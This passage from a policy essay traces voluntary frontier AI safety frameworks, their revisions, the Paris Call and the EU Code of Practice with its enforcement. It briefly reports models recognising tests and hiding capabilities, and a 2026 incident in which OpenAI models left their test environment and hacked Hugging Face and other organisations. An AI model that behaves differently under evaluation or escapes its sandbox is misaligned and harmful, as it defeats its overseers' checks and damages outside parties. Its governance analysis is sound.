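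Supporters of frameworks reply that specific promises, unlike general assurances about safety, give outsiders something to check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose position is close to Anderljung's, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even early policies, such as Anthropic's, reduced risk because they made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures were not ready. But he thought they were no substitute for regulation, partly because some companies would never adopt them.

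Rost also points out that models can now often tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem that better auditors alone would not solve. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds because test results were much less uncertain than risk estimates, but that advantage shrinks if a model can hide what it can do.

### Who published, and what changed

The simplest promise to check is whether a company published a framework at all. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models and helped to popularise these policies, counted 12 in March 2025, a month after the deadline, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). There were still 12 in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

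| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

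Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies had not kept the most basic promise. This is better evidence than the White House scores, because a company could follow good practices without disclosing them, but this promise required it to publish a document. It also bears out Christiano's worry about uneven adoption.

The companies that did publish frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. The Seoul text allows changes if companies explain them publicly. Alaga and colleagues count regular revision in a framework's favour, but a revision can also lower the standard.

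In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Rost notes that outside observers thought this weakened the policy but had no power to object. Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

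OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce publicly that it was relaxing them.

Google DeepMind mostly widened its framework that year. In February it added a section on models that might deceive their developers, and in September it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But the February version said that whether others adopted similar measures might affect how far the company adopted its own.

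In 2023, Anderljung lacked an example of a company dropping a safety practice because of its competitors, and Anthropic's change in 2026 is close to one. OpenAI's clause is close to the trap that he, Koessler and Schuett had described, in which each company excuses its own risks by pointing to everyone else's. The clause is conditional, though, and a company may have reasons for a change besides the one it gives. Both of Anderljung's papers predate these revisions, and it is unclear whether he has commented on them.

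The revisions also test the claim that outsiders can hold companies to published promises. The earlier text was public, so people could see what Anthropic had given up, but this did not prevent the change.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. A day later, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and no longer included Sakana AI, which made nine governments and nine companies. Five of the nine companies had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral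 and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company was to write its own framework. In Paris, the signatories agreed to work on a common framework with shared technical standards and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. That would make it much easier to compare companies in the way Alaga and colleagues wanted. The signatories also committed to sharing information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

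The declaration also comes closer to Anderljung's view of who should judge safety. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. But elsewhere, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

According to Stanciuc, the French group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration does not repeat the Seoul promise to withhold a model that a company cannot make safe enough. Where a national authority has not yet set or recognised any standards, a company that signed has nothing specific to comply with.

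## The EU Code of Practice and the move to binding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and three colleagues, 2024), published soon after the Seoul summit, advised governments to start regulating frontier AI with broad duties, supervise companies closely and write detailed rules later. None of the five worked for an AI company. A few months afterwards, the European Commission appointed Anderljung to help draft the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI may sign and follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

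### Principles first, rules later

Laws can set rules, which specify what people must do, or principles, which specify what they must achieve. A ban on driving above 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For frontier AI, a rule might require a developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol, while a principle might require only that models be safe and secure. Most laws fall somewhere in between.

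With a rule, a company knows in advance what is legal and a regulator can easily check compliance. But whoever writes the rule has to know what would reduce the risk, and rules about a fast-moving technology soon go out of date. Companies may also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. A principle lasts longer and lets the company, which usually knows more than the regulator, choose how to meet it. But companies are then less sure whether they comply, and regulators have to judge each case separately.

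Schuett and colleagues classify what companies already do as self-regulation. That includes testing for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks, the White House and Seoul commitments, and cooperation through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They repeat the earlier points about competition and harm to outsiders, and add that such harm could exceed what a developer could pay in compensation. They also argue that democratic governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society, an argument that would hold even if every company were careful.

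The chapter then considers nine safety practices from a British government list. It suggests fairly specific rules for reporting, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules on security against theft could be moderately specific, since national security agencies already know a lot about it. But a duty to have a safety framework should stay abstract for now, because in 2024 attempts to set capability thresholds were at an early stage, nobody had established best practice for testing, and experts disagreed about which safeguards a dangerous model needed. Even so, the authors thought legislation could be "at least as specific" as the Seoul commitments.

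A company has a motive to interpret a broad duty in its own favor, so this approach depends on supervision. The authors suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before each deployment, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent bodies would test models and audit companies' claims. Governments would also need to hire experts urgently, although the authors think it is much easier to judge a company's safety practices than to specify them.

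They would move towards rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. A more rule-based approach might be better if effective safeguards existed and officials could specify them, if people outside the companies could develop safeguards just as well, and if legal certainty were a main aim. They did not think these conditions had yet been met. They gave no date for the change, so a government could leave vague duties in place for years.

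American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and later moving towards broader principles. The detailed rules burdened operators but did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But the authors point out that, unlike in AI, the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the military had developed it.

### Anderljung's role and the Code's legal force

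Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung as a vice-chair of Working Group 4. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts him in that group with Marietje Schaake and Anka Reuel. The group's official subject was "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk", according to a consultation response from the trade association ACT (2024). Anderljung was one of several people responsible for the text, so no individual measure can be credited to him.

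Signing the Code is optional, and the Code creates no legal duties of its own, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The duties come from the AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also keep it safe and secure. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

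Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act itself. Meta had published a safety framework after Seoul, but Mistral had not. The Code requires Mistral to write one for any model that poses systemic risk.

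### What the Code took from company frameworks

Much of the safety and security chapter builds on existing company practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices. For most measures, it found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, keeps three familiar elements but changes each one.

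The Code ties the deadline for a company's written framework to each model, whereas the Seoul commitments set a fixed date, which many companies missed. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must notify the AI Office, which enforces these duties within the Commission, of the framework and then carry it out. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. Under this system, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to stop training, but it would have had to justify the new framework to a regulator as state of the art.

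However, the public may see less, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code's risk tiers serve the same purpose as the thresholds in company frameworks. A company must define the tiers, justify them, and say which safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached, which the Seoul commitments did not require. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess it again. The company still proposes the tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk, although Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had argued that regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits.

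The Seoul commitments let companies exclude outsiders altogether. The Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the company, to test a model before release. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluators. This is much stricter than the Seoul commitments, although a shortage of good evaluators could make the second exception common. The Code is as loose as the Seoul commitments about wider outside influence, because it only requires a framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from governments and others affects the decision to proceed.

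GovAI lists *Frontier AI Auditing* among Anderljung's publications and says the paper proposes that third parties rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their models.

The Code also resembles the approach in *From Principles to Rules*. The Act states a broad duty, the Code describes a way to meet it, and each company fills in the details under a regulator's supervision. A company may use a different method if it can show that the result is at least as safe. The Code is therefore a fair test of the advice in Anderljung's chapter, although the resemblance does not prove that the chapter shaped the Code, since the Act already provided for codes of practice.

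### What the drafters said about it

When the Code came out in July 2025, Anderljung and the other chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter publicly called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They also said that it had required difficult trade-offs and could be a starting point for global standards. It is unclear whether Anderljung has assessed the finished Code in his own name.

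Most of their statement covers what the Commission still had to do. They wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, so they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to cover only the most advanced models. They also called for a dedicated whistleblower channel and a unit to follow technical progress.

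Their most urgent request was for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from leading AI companies by approaching people directly, paying them unusually well and hiring them quickly. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) likewise argued that the Code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

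### Enforcement so far

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct problems, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the office can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

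These powers are far stronger than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments, but they fall short of the licensing that Anderljung favoured in 2023. Developers don't need permission to release a model, so the AI Office has to notice a problem before it can step in.

An early test case came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

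The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The regulator could demand more, whereas under a purely voluntary system the matter could have ended with those documents.

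It may not be able to do much with the answers, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that both companies were expected to face EU investigations.

The Commission has met some of the drafters' requests, such as opening a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The drafters' figure of 100 may not refer to exactly the same group of people, but the shortfall is serious for a system in which companies write their own frameworks and officials have to judge whether those frameworks are good enough.

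### American and British law

Two American states have also made safety frameworks a legal requirement. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

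California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. This makes published promises enforceable, unlike the Seoul commitments. But a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and the law sets no level of acceptable risk. The EU's fines can be much larger, and the AI Office can challenge the quality of a framework. California's advantage is that companies must publish the framework itself, though they may redact sensitive parts. It is unclear whether Anderljung has commented on either state law.

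In early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI but had passed none, so federal policy still relied on voluntary promises such as the White House accord. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill a year later. The drafters of the EU Code noted in July 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had no regulation to enforce. The summary of *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on British policy that Anderljung co-wrote, describes Britain's approach as less cautious than the EU's.

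### Could the law fix a low standard?

A law based on industry practice may turn whatever companies find convenient into the legal standard. Anderljung worried in 2023 that early standards would be too weak for later risks. The Code is open to this objection because many of its measures had precedents in company documents and companies took part in drafting it. Once a regulator accepts a company's framework, the company also has less reason to do better.

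The reply is that the Commission can ask for more as testing improves, without waiting for a new law. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code describes only one way of doing so. The Code also partly guards against stagnation by saying that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art", so one company's better method could raise expectations for the others. This safeguard is weaker if the leading companies all relax their policies together, as some began to do in 2025 and 2026.

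Legal duties can also be loosened, or delayed before anyone has had to meet them. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The postponement did not affect the duties on frontier models.
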